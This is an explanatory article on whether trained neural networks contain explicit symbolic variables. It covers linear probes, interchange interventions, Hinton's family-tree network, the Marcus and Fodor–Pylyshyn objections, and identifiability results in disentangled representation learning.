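# Do Learned Neural Representations Contain Explicit Symbolic Variables?

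## What a symbolic variable is and how to test for one inside a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the pixels of a photograph into the name of an animal, or the words of a text so far into a guess at the next word. Engineers choose the form of the arithmetic, but its millions or billions of constants come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Between input and output, the network computes further lists of numbers, called its internal representations, which nobody has labelled. Ordinary programs and most scientific theories, by contrast, use variables that somebody defined and that appear by name in rules, such as a speed, a price or the subject of a sentence. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s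 about whether learned representations contain anything similar. Researchers can now test part of that question experimentally through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

### Variables in a program

The code `x = 5; y = x` illustrates most of the terms. Here `x` and `y` are variables, which are places that can hold different values at different times, and 5 is a value. The first instruction binds `x` to 5. This link is called a binding, and the program can change it. For example, adding `x = 7` on the next line would change what `x` holds and nothing else. The second instruction, `y = x`, is a rule that copies whatever `x` holds into `y`, and it does not contain the number 5. The letter `x` is a name chosen for the programmer's benefit, and the program would run the same way if "apples" replaced it throughout.

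Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, treats variables, values, bindings and operations over variables as the core of symbol manipulation. For Marcus, their great advantage is that they don't depend on experience. A program with the rule y = x + 2 can apply it to any number, including numbers it has never handled, while machine learning typically approximates a function from examples. Researchers also use "binding" for the link between a thing and its attributes. For example, a system representing a scene with a red circle and a blue square has to record which colour belongs to which shape.

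Whether a network has such places matters to anyone who wants to reason with it, understand it or fix it. A rule over variables works the same way for any value of x, so one can find out what y would have been had x been 7 by changing that value and running the program again. An explanation in terms of variables can be short and still describe the mechanism. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that a faithful explanation of this kind could give guarantees about how a model will behave, and that its absence could be grounds for distrust. A programmer who finds the wrong number in x can correct it once, and every later line that reads x gets the right number. If the same information is stored in many unmapped places, correcting one may leave the others unchanged.

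### The numbers inside a network

A network computes in stages called layers. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is an activation, and each position in that list is a neuron (or unit). Most current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it. A layer's attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and its other main component, the multilayer perceptron, transforms each position separately. At any depth, the stream equals the initial code for the token plus everything the heads and perceptrons have added so far, a sum written out in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

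The simplest way for such lists to hold information about things is to give each thing its own neuron, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many things. They note that a name seems harder to attach to a pattern than to a single neuron. They also warn against treating distributed representations as an alternative to the structured schemes of classical AI, and prefer to see them as one way of implementing those schemes. Showing that a network spreads its information over many neurons therefore does not settle whether it has variables.

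An explicit variable in a network is a part of the network's state that holds one of several values, that an experimenter can set separately from the rest of the state, and that later computation uses in the same way whatever the value. The part does not have to be a neuron.

### Colour and shape in two neurons

Suppose a network with two neurons has to represent one object, which is either red or blue and either a circle or a square. If each neuron holds one property, the first might hold colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and the second shape (1 for circle, −1 for square). Rotating this code by 45 degrees makes the first neuron hold (colour − shape)/√2 and the second hold (colour + shape)/√2.

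| Object | Tidy code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Red square | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

The four objects still have four different codes, exactly as far apart as before, so the rotation has destroyed no information. But the labels "colour" and "shape" no longer fit either neuron. When the first neuron's activation is 0, the object may be a red circle or a blue square. Its best label is now something like "red square versus blue circle".

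Both variables remain easy to recover. Adding the two neurons' values and dividing by √2 gives colour, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives shape. The next layer of a network already computes weighted sums like these, so the rotation adds almost no computation, even though it makes the variables hard for a person to see. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, make the same point with pairs of letters. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, [3, 1] is easy to read as CA. Stretching, rotating and shifting the code hides this pattern from a human reader but leaves the geometry intact, and a network can easily undo the change.

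An experiment on a real network supports this. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained to recognise places. They counted the visual concepts that had a matching unit among the 256 in one layer. When they randomly rotated the layer's axes, 80% fewer concepts had a match. The rotated layer was exactly as good for telling images apart, because the next layer could undo the rotation and produce identical outputs. The result also shows that AlexNet's original axes were special, since otherwise random axes would have matched about as many concepts.

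Barez and colleagues expect this inside a multilayer perceptron, where a nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero) acts on each neuron separately and so singles out the neuron axes. The residual stream has no such operation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation experiment on image networks without such a function at the tested layer. Rotation left the number of interpretable units unchanged in one network and increased it in another. So even if a residual stream contains the variables, there is no particular reason to expect a neuron-by-neuron search to find them. By a theorem that matters for networks trained on images, data alone do not pick out the right axes either.

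The two-neuron code has a different problem when there are two objects and the network simply adds their codes. In the tidy version, a red circle with a blue square gives (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0), and a blue circle with a red square also gives (0, 0). The sum records that there is one object of each colour and one of each shape, but not which colour goes with which shape. McCoy and colleagues describe the same problem with sentences. Adding one vector each for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same total for "cats chase dogs" as for "dogs chase cats". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and a network that handles sentences must have some way round it.

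### Four tests

A **linear probe** tests whether an observer can read the variable's value off the activation. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each neuron's number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The experimenter trains it on activations for which the answer is known and scores it on new ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a model that translates between English and French. If a probe on the first hidden layer can identify the input language, that layer carries the information.

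The probe is restricted to weighted sums because of a common worry, reported by Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*, that a more complex probe may infer things the network itself never uses. Information can also be present but hard to extract. The retina's output, for example, contains the identity of the object in view, but a simple readout could extract it only after much further processing (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Use and usability*). Success with a linear probe indicates that the information is both present and in a form that a next stage could easily use.

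**Intervention.** An intervention changes an activation while the network runs, to see whether the output changes as the proposed variable predicts. The usual form is the swap, or interchange intervention: run the network on a source input, copy part of its activation into a run on a target input, and let the computation finish. For a variable that lies across several neurons the swap has to take place on the right axes. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, write it as

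new state = Q⁻¹[(1 − D) Q · target + D Q · source],

where Q rotates the activation onto the proposed axes, D selects the axes that belong to the variable, and Q⁻¹ rotates the result back. To give the red circle the colour of a blue square, rotate (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41) back to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), replace the first number to get (−1, 1), and rotate again. The outcome is (−1.41, 0), the code for a blue circle.

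Swapping single neurons instead can give a false negative, as Geiger and colleagues show with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. On the inputs (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. If the first neuron represented the first input, replacing its value with the one from a run on (1, 1) would change the output to "true". That value is 0.60, so the sum reaches only 1.54 and the output stays "false". If the experimenter undoes the rotation before swapping, every swap has the effect that the two-variable program predicts. The share of swaps that have the predicted effect is called interchange intervention accuracy. A high score is weaker evidence when the search for a match has more freedom.

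**Generalisation.** The program's copying rule works for 5, for 7, and for numbers it has never copied. To test a network for generalisation, researchers check whether its machinery also works for values, or combinations of values, that were absent from training. Grant and colleagues trained networks to read a row of tokens and answer with a row of equal length, from 1 to 20, but left out lengths 4, 9, 14 and 17 to test later. All four fall between lengths used in training, so this is a fairly mild version of the test, and a row of 40 would be harder.

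Almost anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", and this ability to recombine familiar parts systematically has long counted as evidence for symbols in the mind. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks show comparable abilities and that this weakens the inference from ability to symbols. If they are right, good answers to new questions are not enough to establish that a network has variables. The test must also trace how the network computes those answers internally.

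A variable is nameable if a person can state its meaning in words that predict when it changes and what changing it does. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. In the deepest layer they examined this way, raters had found 194 of 256 units interpretable. Raters accepted the automatically chosen label for 71% of those 194 units, and a human-written label for 91%. This tests only the first half of the definition, because it doesn't measure what changing a unit does.

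### Why one pass does not bring the next

A probe can recover information from a network's activations even when the network doesn't use that information to produce its answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a transformer that counts black shapes in an image. It keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, for each patch of the image and one more for a summary position, from which it takes its answer. In the final layers, a linear probe on the activation of a patch that contains a shape recovers the total count more than 90% of the time. Yet replacing that activation with one from an image with a different count leaves the answer unchanged. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the answer is already fixed at the summary position by then.

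In the middle layers they found the reverse. Probes on the same patches did poorly, but a swap could change an answer of 1 to 2. When they copied a patch from an image with four shapes into a run on an image with one, the answer rose to 2 but never to 4. The patch therefore influenced the output but did not set the count, as a count variable would.

A network can also encode information it doesn't use by accident. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A small nonlinear probe on one of these networks still distinguished past from present tense with 82% accuracy, the same as after training on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors used at the start of training. With random starting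 vectors, accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found only weak overlap between the components a probe weights most heavily and those the model's behaviour is sensitive to.

The later steps also have gaps. A network might contain twenty separate routines, one for each number in its training data. Every swap among those numbers could then give the right result, even if the network failed on a twenty-first number. A variable that passes the first three tests may also have no name. Barez and colleagues allow for units of information that a network reuses across many contexts but that people have no words for.

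## Hinton's family-tree network and the objection that it had no variables

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on facts about two invented families. It was one of the first networks whose internal units people could interpret. Hinton showed that it had learned which generation each person belonged to, although no training example mentioned generations. Critics replied that such features are not variables, because the network could not apply what it had learned to anyone outside the two families.

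### The network

The families, one English and one Italian, have twelve members each and the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Hinton wrote the trees out as facts of the form (person 1, relationship, person 2), using twelve relationships such as father, wife, aunt and nephew. For example, Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer. If a pair of aunts or uncles counts as one fact, the trees contain 104 facts. (Listing each aunt and uncle separately would make it 112.)

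The network receives a person and a relationship and has to output everyone who fits. Its input layer has one unit for each of 24 people and one for each of 12 relationships. To ask for Colin's aunts, the experimenter switches on the Colin unit and the aunt unit and leaves the rest at 0. This code contains no information about which people are similar, since any two people's codes differ in exactly the same way. The 24 person units feed a group of only six units, and the 12 relationship units feed another six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one for each possible answer.

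Each unit multiplied its inputs by connection weights, added up the results, and squashed the total into the range from 0 to 1. The weights started out small and random. Training used back-propagation, an algorithm that calculates how much each weight contributed to the error at the output and adjusts it to reduce that error. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, the correct output units were always above 0.8 and all the others below 0.2. Hinton also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large, which made the finished network easier to interpret.

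### Nationality, generation and branch

Each person has a single input unit, so the weights from it to the group of six show how the network encodes that person. Hinton found that unit 1 mainly separates English from Italian people. Unit 2 encodes generation, with intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. Nationality has little effect on most of the other units, so an English person and their Italian counterpart have very similar codes. Much of what the network learns about one family therefore carries over to the other.

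The network learned these features without being given them, because they make the answers easier to compute. In the example of Colin's aunts, 12 of the 24 people are English, six of those belong to the generation above Colin's, and three of the six are women. Excluding Colin's mother, Victoria, leaves the two correct answers. A step such as "an aunt is one generation up" helps with many questions, so it is a better use of a unit than storing one fact. Hinton calls such a step, from features of the person and the relationship to a feature of the answer, a micro-inference.

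None of the six person units encodes sex. Hinton suggests this is probably because each of the twelve relationships already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always female), so the first person's sex adds no information. One of the six relationship units only predicts the sex of the answer. If the list had included "spouse", the first person's sex would have been useful. The features therefore depend on the questions in the training set as well as on the families.

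Generation passes the naming test, at least for predicting when the unit's activation changes. A linear probe could also read generation from unit 2 alone. That is weak evidence here, because a probe on the input layer could identify nationality just as well by giving every English person's unit a weight of 1 and every Italian's a weight of −1. Hinton did not report an intervention, but an obvious one would be to set unit 1 to its Italian value while asking for Colin's aunts, and see whether the answer changes to Gina and Angela, the aunts of Colin's counterpart Alfonso. Everything the later layers receive about the first person passes through the six units, so changing all six to Alfonso's values would produce Alfonso's aunts, but it is unknown whether changing unit 1 alone would be enough.

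### Held-out facts and new people

Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it each time on the four remaining facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple associations between names could not have produced these results, because the person in each test question had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct one, so the correlations favored wrong answers. Four facts is a very small test, however. A recent reproduction by cybertronai, on trees of a slightly different shape, also got three out of four, after about two seconds of training on a laptop. Its one mistake was to name Gina's grandmother instead of her mother.

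These tests used new combinations of familiar people and relationships. Hinton also considers a new person, Jane. If the network represents Jane as old, an existing micro-inference will lead it to predict an old husband. But the network first needs a code for Jane. A 25th input unit would start with random weights to the group of six units, and only training on facts about Jane could set them. To give Jane as an answer, the network would also need a 25th output unit, with its own weights to learn.

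Marcus (1998) made this objection in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*. Someone who learns that Abel is Cain's sibling can infer that Cain is Abel's sibling without knowing anything else about either of them, by using the rule that if x is the sibling of y, then y is the sibling of x. The family-tree network cannot make this inference for new names.

A nameable feature differs from a variable that can take new values. The network has learned a generation for each of 24 people, while the x in the sibling rule can be anyone. The six person units together are closer to a variable than any one of them, since they represent Colin for one question and Sophia for the next. Marcus allows that a bank of units could be described as a variable and its activity as the current value. But training has fitted the later layers to 24 values of this variable, and a new person has no value until further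 training provides one.

### "John loves the girl"

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn raise a broader objection to connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind through networks of simple units. They start from people's ability to understand a familiar sentence with its parts swapped, which they call systematicity. A traveller who has memorised a phrase book might know "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", whereas native speakers who understand one always understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought is systematic too. They explain this by saying that the two thoughts are made of the same parts, called constituents, in different positions, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.

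They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first follows a rule that whenever "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The rule also works for "C and D", because each expression literally contains its parts. The second machine is a network in which a node for "A and B" excites a node for A. The "A and B" node has no part that means A, although its label does, and "C and D" needs a separate node and a separate link.

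Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that learned features do not fill this gap. A network may encode a cup partly by the feature "has a handle", but that feature is not part of the concept the way "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". By the same reasoning, Colin's generation is a fact about Colin, not part of the thought that Margaret is Colin's aunt.

They also reject a scheme that Hinton favoured, in which each role has its own units. A unit for John as the one who loves and a unit for John as the one who is loved share only the spelling of their labels, so a network could easily have one without the other. The scheme also has the binding problem. The features John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient fit both "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". More specific features, such as John as the agent of loving Mary, would separate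 the two, but the network would then need about as many features as the language has sentences.

The family-tree network does use separate units for each role. A pattern over six units represents Colin as the person in the question, while an output unit with its own weights represents him as an answer. Nothing in the network links the two. Hinton knew of this problem and mentions an earlier solution that gives each concept one standard code and adds machinery to translate it into each role, but the family-tree network does not use that solution. Hinton also had a reason to want role-specific codes. To fill the gap in "c-ip", it helps to search for words with c in first place and i in third, and a unit for "c in first place" does that more directly than separate units for the letter and its position.

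Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that engineers could build a symbol-manipulating computer out of a network, but they argue that such a network would implement the classical theory of mind rather than compete with it. That matters to psychologists choosing between classical and connectionist theories, but much less to whether networks contain variables, because a network that learned to implement a symbol system would contain them.

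Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. One attempt from the same year was Paul Smolensky's tensor product, which binds a role to its filler by multiplying their vectors. However, designing a network with structured representations does not show that a network will learn them from examples.

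### Copying even numbers

Marcus tested learning with one of the simplest possible rules, copying the input. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) gives a version with four binary digits. The examples pair 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 each with itself, and the question is what goes with 1111. People typically answer 1111. But the example inputs all end in 0, so they are even numbers, and they fit another rule equally well. That rule is to copy the input if it is even and subtract 1 if it is odd, which gives 1110.

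In the 1998 experiments, Marcus used networks with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten outputs. A network trained on all 1,024 ten-digit binary strings learned to copy them, but one trained only on the even numbers output 1111111110 when given 1111111111. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference.

The explanation is in the formula that back-propagation uses to change a weight. For the connection from hidden unit a to output unit j, it is

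change in weight = r × (tⱼ − yⱼ) × yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) × hₐ,

where r is the learning rate, tⱼ is the correct value of output j, yⱼ is its actual value and hₐ is the activation of the hidden unit. No other output appears in the formula. Nine output units can therefore learn to copy their digits while the tenth, whose correct value was always 0 in training, learns to output 0. There is a similar problem on the input side. The formula multiplies each change by the activation of the unit that the connection comes from, and the tenth input was always 0, so its weights never moved from their random starting values. The outputs do affect one another indirectly, through the hidden units they share, but each still has to learn its own connections from those units.

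An ordinary computer also copies a number digit by digit, with a separate connection for each digit. Marcus points out that a network with the right weights has essentially the same wiring as a copying circuit, so the argument is about what networks learn, not what they can represent. An engineer installs every connection in the circuit, whereas back-propagation has to learn each one from examples that use it. A network that holds the whole number in a single unit avoids this problem because a few examples are enough to set its one weight to 1, and it can then copy any number. However, it cannot learn an arbitrary list, such as the phone numbers in a directory.

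Marcus also trained a network to copy all ten-digit strings, then trained it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It failed to reverse odd numbers, even though it had already learned to copy a 1 in the last place. He also tested a type of network, designed by the psychologist Jeffrey Elman, that reads a sentence word by word and predicts the next word. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

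Elman replied in 1998 with an example in which such a network did generalise. Marcus objected that the example stayed within the range of the training data and, unlike copying, did not require a new output for each new input. He also granted that the networks' answers are mathematically reasonable. They are a problem only for a model of abilities that people extend freely to new items, as seven-month-old infants appear to do with patterns of syllables.

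The blicket result depends partly on giving each word its own unit, which leaves a new word's weights untrained. Current language models build unfamiliar words out of familiar tokens, and they complete the sentence easily. The failure is therefore specific to a particular combination of encoding, architecture and training, and is weak evidence about whether other trained networks have variables that can take new values.

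### Hinton's later account

Hinton now presents the family-tree network as a forerunner of these models. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in 2025, he called it a tiny language model from 1985. He said it unified the theory that a word's meaning is a set of features with the theory that its meaning lies in its relations to other words. The network turns words into features and uses the interactions between features to predict the next word, without storing any sentences. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky use the same example in their course slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, to discuss what it means to have a concept. R&D World reported that Hinton told the Ai4 conference that the model had been "a theory of how people learn what words mean" and that supporters of symbolic rules had never made their own account work.

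In an interview for WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton said that a symbol's only property is that it is the same as or different from another symbol, whereas a vector also captures what a word is similar to. The six person units show how useful similarity can be, but Marcus's examples depend on sameness. Completing "a blicket is a" requires knowing only that the missing word is the same as the earlier one, and the features of roses and tulips don't help with that.

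## Factors of images and a pendulum learned from pixels

Hinton's family-tree network received each person as a separate input unit, but a photograph of a red ball is a grid of numbers, and no single pixel holds the ball's position, size or colour. In the 2010s many researchers hoped that a network could learn such quantities without labels, with one unit for each, just by compressing and reconstructing images. They call such a representation disentangled.

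In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) describe the assumption behind this hope, which is that each image x comes from a short list of numbers z. These numbers are called factors, and there is one for each independent property, such as pose or lighting. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of the representation's numbers, or a small group of them. People could then name each number and change the lighting in a scene by changing one of them. Many researchers also expected that learning later tasks from such a representation would take fewer examples.

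### A price on information

The usual tool is the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image into a few hidden numbers, called latents, and the decoder turns the latents back into an image. For each latent the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution they define. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, introduced a version that maximises the average, over training images x, of

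E[log p_θ(x | z)] − β × D_KL(q_φ(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here z is the list of latents, and φ and θ are the weights of the encoder and the decoder. The encoder's distribution over z for image x is q_φ(z | x), and E is the average over draws from it. The decoder assigns probability p_θ(x | z) to the original image, so the first term is higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. The prior p(z) is fixed, and under it the latents are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior and is 0 when they are equal. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference, and β = 1 gives the ordinary variational autoencoder.

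For a single latent with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A latent that carries no information about the image always has mean 0 and variance 1, so its divergence is 0. One with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 is much more precise and has a divergence of about 2.3, which adds about 9.2 to the loss if β is 4. Training therefore favours precise latents only where they improve the rebuilt image a lot. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), a higher β restricts how much the latents can encode and encourages a more factorised code. The idea is that a network with little capacity will use it for whichever factor reduces the rebuilding error most. Position might come first, since a shape in the wrong place gets many pixels wrong.

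This account of training is plausible, but it does not prove that the latents will match the true factors. Choosing β also requires some human judgement. Higgins and colleagues suggest using weak labels or looking at the results.

### Two sets of factors behind the same images

Suppose that every image shows a disc, and that its horizontal position z₁ and its size z₂ are independent standard normal variables (measured from their averages, so that negative values make sense). Now define two other quantities by the 45-degree rotation that scrambled colour and shape in the two-neuron code:

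w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is (1/2π) × exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation leaves that distance unchanged, because w₁² + w₂² = z₁² + z₂². So w₁ and w₂ are also independent standard normal variables. A decoder that receives w₁ and w₂ can rotate them back and draw the same disc, so it produces every image exactly as often as the original decoder.

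A disc with position 1 and size 1 has w-values (0, 1.41). Moving it to position 2 without resizing it changes both values, giving (0.71, 2.12). A network with one unit for w₁ and another for w₂ is perfectly disentangled if the w's are the true factors, but thoroughly entangled if the z's are. No number of images can determine which pair is the true one. The prior in the β-VAE objective can't either, because both pairs match it.

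Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. For any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z (formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j). Anyone who has only the images cannot tell whether they came from z or from f(z), and a representation that separates the factors of one must mix those of the other.

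Rotation alone would not prove this, because most distributions are not round. Two uniform variables fill a square, for example, and a rotation stands the square on its corner. The proof therefore reshapes the factors first:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Call this step g.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard normal value at that percentile. Call this step h.
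3. Multiply the list of normal values by a matrix A that rotates or reflects it and has no zero entries. The results are again independent standard normals.
4. Undo step h and then step g.

The full function is f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(z)))). Steps g and h treat each factor separately, so all the mixing comes from A, and since A has no zero entries, every output depends on every input. For example, two uniform factors at 0.84 and 0.50 correspond to normal values of 1 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.71 and 0.71, both at the 76th percentile, so f gives (0.76, 0.76). Lowering only the first factor to 0.50 changes both outputs to 0.50. Infinitely many matrices A are suitable, so there are infinitely many such functions f.

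Specialists can overlook scramblings like these. In 2021 Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan posted a theorem that factors are identifiable if the range of each does not depend on the values of the others. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, using points spread evenly over a square. They rotated each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, leaving the points near the edges in place. The points still fill the square evenly, but neither new coordinate is a function of just one old coordinate. Wang and Jordan then added an assumption to their theorem.

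The network can still contain an explicit position variable even though the images do not single out its axis, because a weighted sum of the rotated numbers gives the disc's position, as with colour and shape in the two-neuron code. If the scrambling is nonlinear, the variable follows a curve and a linear probe may miss it. The theorem also covers arbitrary data. Locatello and colleagues point out that real images may have structure that leads training to the true factors anyway, so whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

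### More than 12,000 trained models

Locatello and colleagues tested six methods, including β-VAE, on seven image datasets. They varied how strongly each method encouraged disentanglement, using six settings with 50 random seeds each. All the networks had the same architecture and ten latents. The images were mostly artificial, such as simple shapes and rendered cars, and one dataset placed the shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream*. The true factors were known, so they could score each model.

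One of the six scores, the mutual information gap, compares the two latents that carry the most information about a factor. It is 1 if one latent holds all the information about the factor and no other holds any. It is 0 if the two are equally informative, as w₁ and w₂ are about the disc's position.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases, a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

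That would matter less if researchers could recognise a good run without labels, but the study found no reliable way to do so. Neither the rebuilding error nor the other label-free measures consistently predicted the scores. When the best settings from one set of images were used on another, the resulting models did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time, not much better than chance. Even a reliably good setting would not remove the variation between seeds.

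The study also tested whether disentanglement made later learning easier. It trained predictors to recover the true factors from the latents, then divided their accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with a higher ratio, even for boosted decision trees, which split on one latent at a time and so should benefit when each latent encodes a single factor. This is only limited evidence that disentanglement doesn't help, because the task was very simple and, as Locatello and colleagues note, the models did not reliably disentangle the factors. Their commentary a year later cites work that found disentanglement useful for fairness, for visual reasoning and on robotic data.

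### Data that settle the axes

More images of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity, but Ghosh and colleagues list other kinds of data that can: extra observed variables, structure in time or space, and several views of the same thing.

Suppose each disc image comes with a label, "indoors" or "outdoors". Outdoors, the variance of the disc's position rises from 1 to 4, while the variance of its size stays at 1. The covariance of w₁ and w₂ is half the difference between these variances, so it is 0 indoors and 1.5 outdoors. Only z₁ and z₂ are independent in both settings, so a method that looks for latents with this property can reject the rotated pair. (Ruling out nonlinear scramblings requires labels that change the distributions in more ways.) Photographs often come with a time, a place or a caption, so a label is easy to find, but the independence condition is harder to meet. Barin-Pacela,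 Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, observe that bananas tend to be yellow, cows tend to stand on grass and camels on sand. Few labels would make such properties independent of one another.

Pairs of images provide a more direct test. Two images that differ only in the disc's size have the same z₁ but different values for both w's, so a method that rewards codes in which few numbers change will favour the z's. A robot or a simulator can produce such pairs, and successive video frames come close, but existing collections of photographs rarely contain them. The simplest way to choose between the codes is to label the factors themselves, and some networks use such labels during training to tie each unit to a named concept.

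Interventions, such as changing one factor in some of the scenes, can also determine the axes. Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data*, compare the theorems for factors that may cause one another. Interventions that cut a factor off from its causes can identify all the factors and the links between them, while those that only change how a factor responds to its causes identify less. But they consider it debatable whether such interventions are reasonable to assume, since a factor that someone can set directly is arguably no longer hidden. Interventions can also be too expensive or unethical. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) notes that interventional data require some control over how the data are generated. It aims to identify only the variables that matter for a given task, which requires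 weaker assumptions.

Welch and colleagues also worked out what can be recovered without interventions. They assume that the factors affect one another through nonlinear functions with added Gaussian noise, and that each observed number is a weighted sum of the factors. Under these assumptions, each factor can be recovered only up to a mixture with others at its own level of the causal graph or further upstream, and they proved that no method can separate the factors further. Images do not meet the second assumption, because pixels are not weighted sums of positions and sizes.

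Barin-Pacela and colleagues use a different method that needs neither labels nor independent factors. They assume that the density of the factors has sudden jumps, and that each jump occurs at a fixed value of one factor, whatever the values of the others. For instance, discs of every size might be much more common just left of a wall than just right of it. If the images depend on the factors through a smooth, invertible function, that function can bend the line where the density jumps but cannot remove it or create a new one. If each factor has at least one such jump, and the jumps meet some conditions on how they connect, the lines form a grid. A network that finds a smooth code in which the grid is straight has recovered each image's cell in the grid, up to the order and direction of the axes.

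The theorem identifies only a coarse version of each factor. With jumps at 0.5 and 2.0, it does not distinguish 0.6 from 1.9, because both values fall in the same cell. It also does not help with the two normal variables in the disc example, whose density has no jumps. For natural images, it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that the jumps extend across the full range of the other factors without already knowing the factors.

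*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) treats exact recovery as generally unrealistic for modern models and aims for recovery within an error ε. It separates agreement between training runs from agreement with the truth. For a class of models with nonlinear decoders, it proves that runs agree within this error, up to a linear ambiguity. Independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the latents are as independent as possible, can resolve much of that ambiguity. Agreement with the truth requires further assumptions about how the data arose. Even agreement between runs is not guaranteed in general, since dictionaries of features trained on the same language model can differ from one run to the next.

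### Natural latents

A different question is whether two learners can translate their variables into each other's, even if neither has the true ones. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or latent, and their latents may differ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

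They answer that her latent has to meet two conditions. The first, mediation, is that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known. They assume that Bob's latent meets this condition too. The second, redundancy, is that each part alone is enough to work out the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and two chunks that are far apart share no other information.

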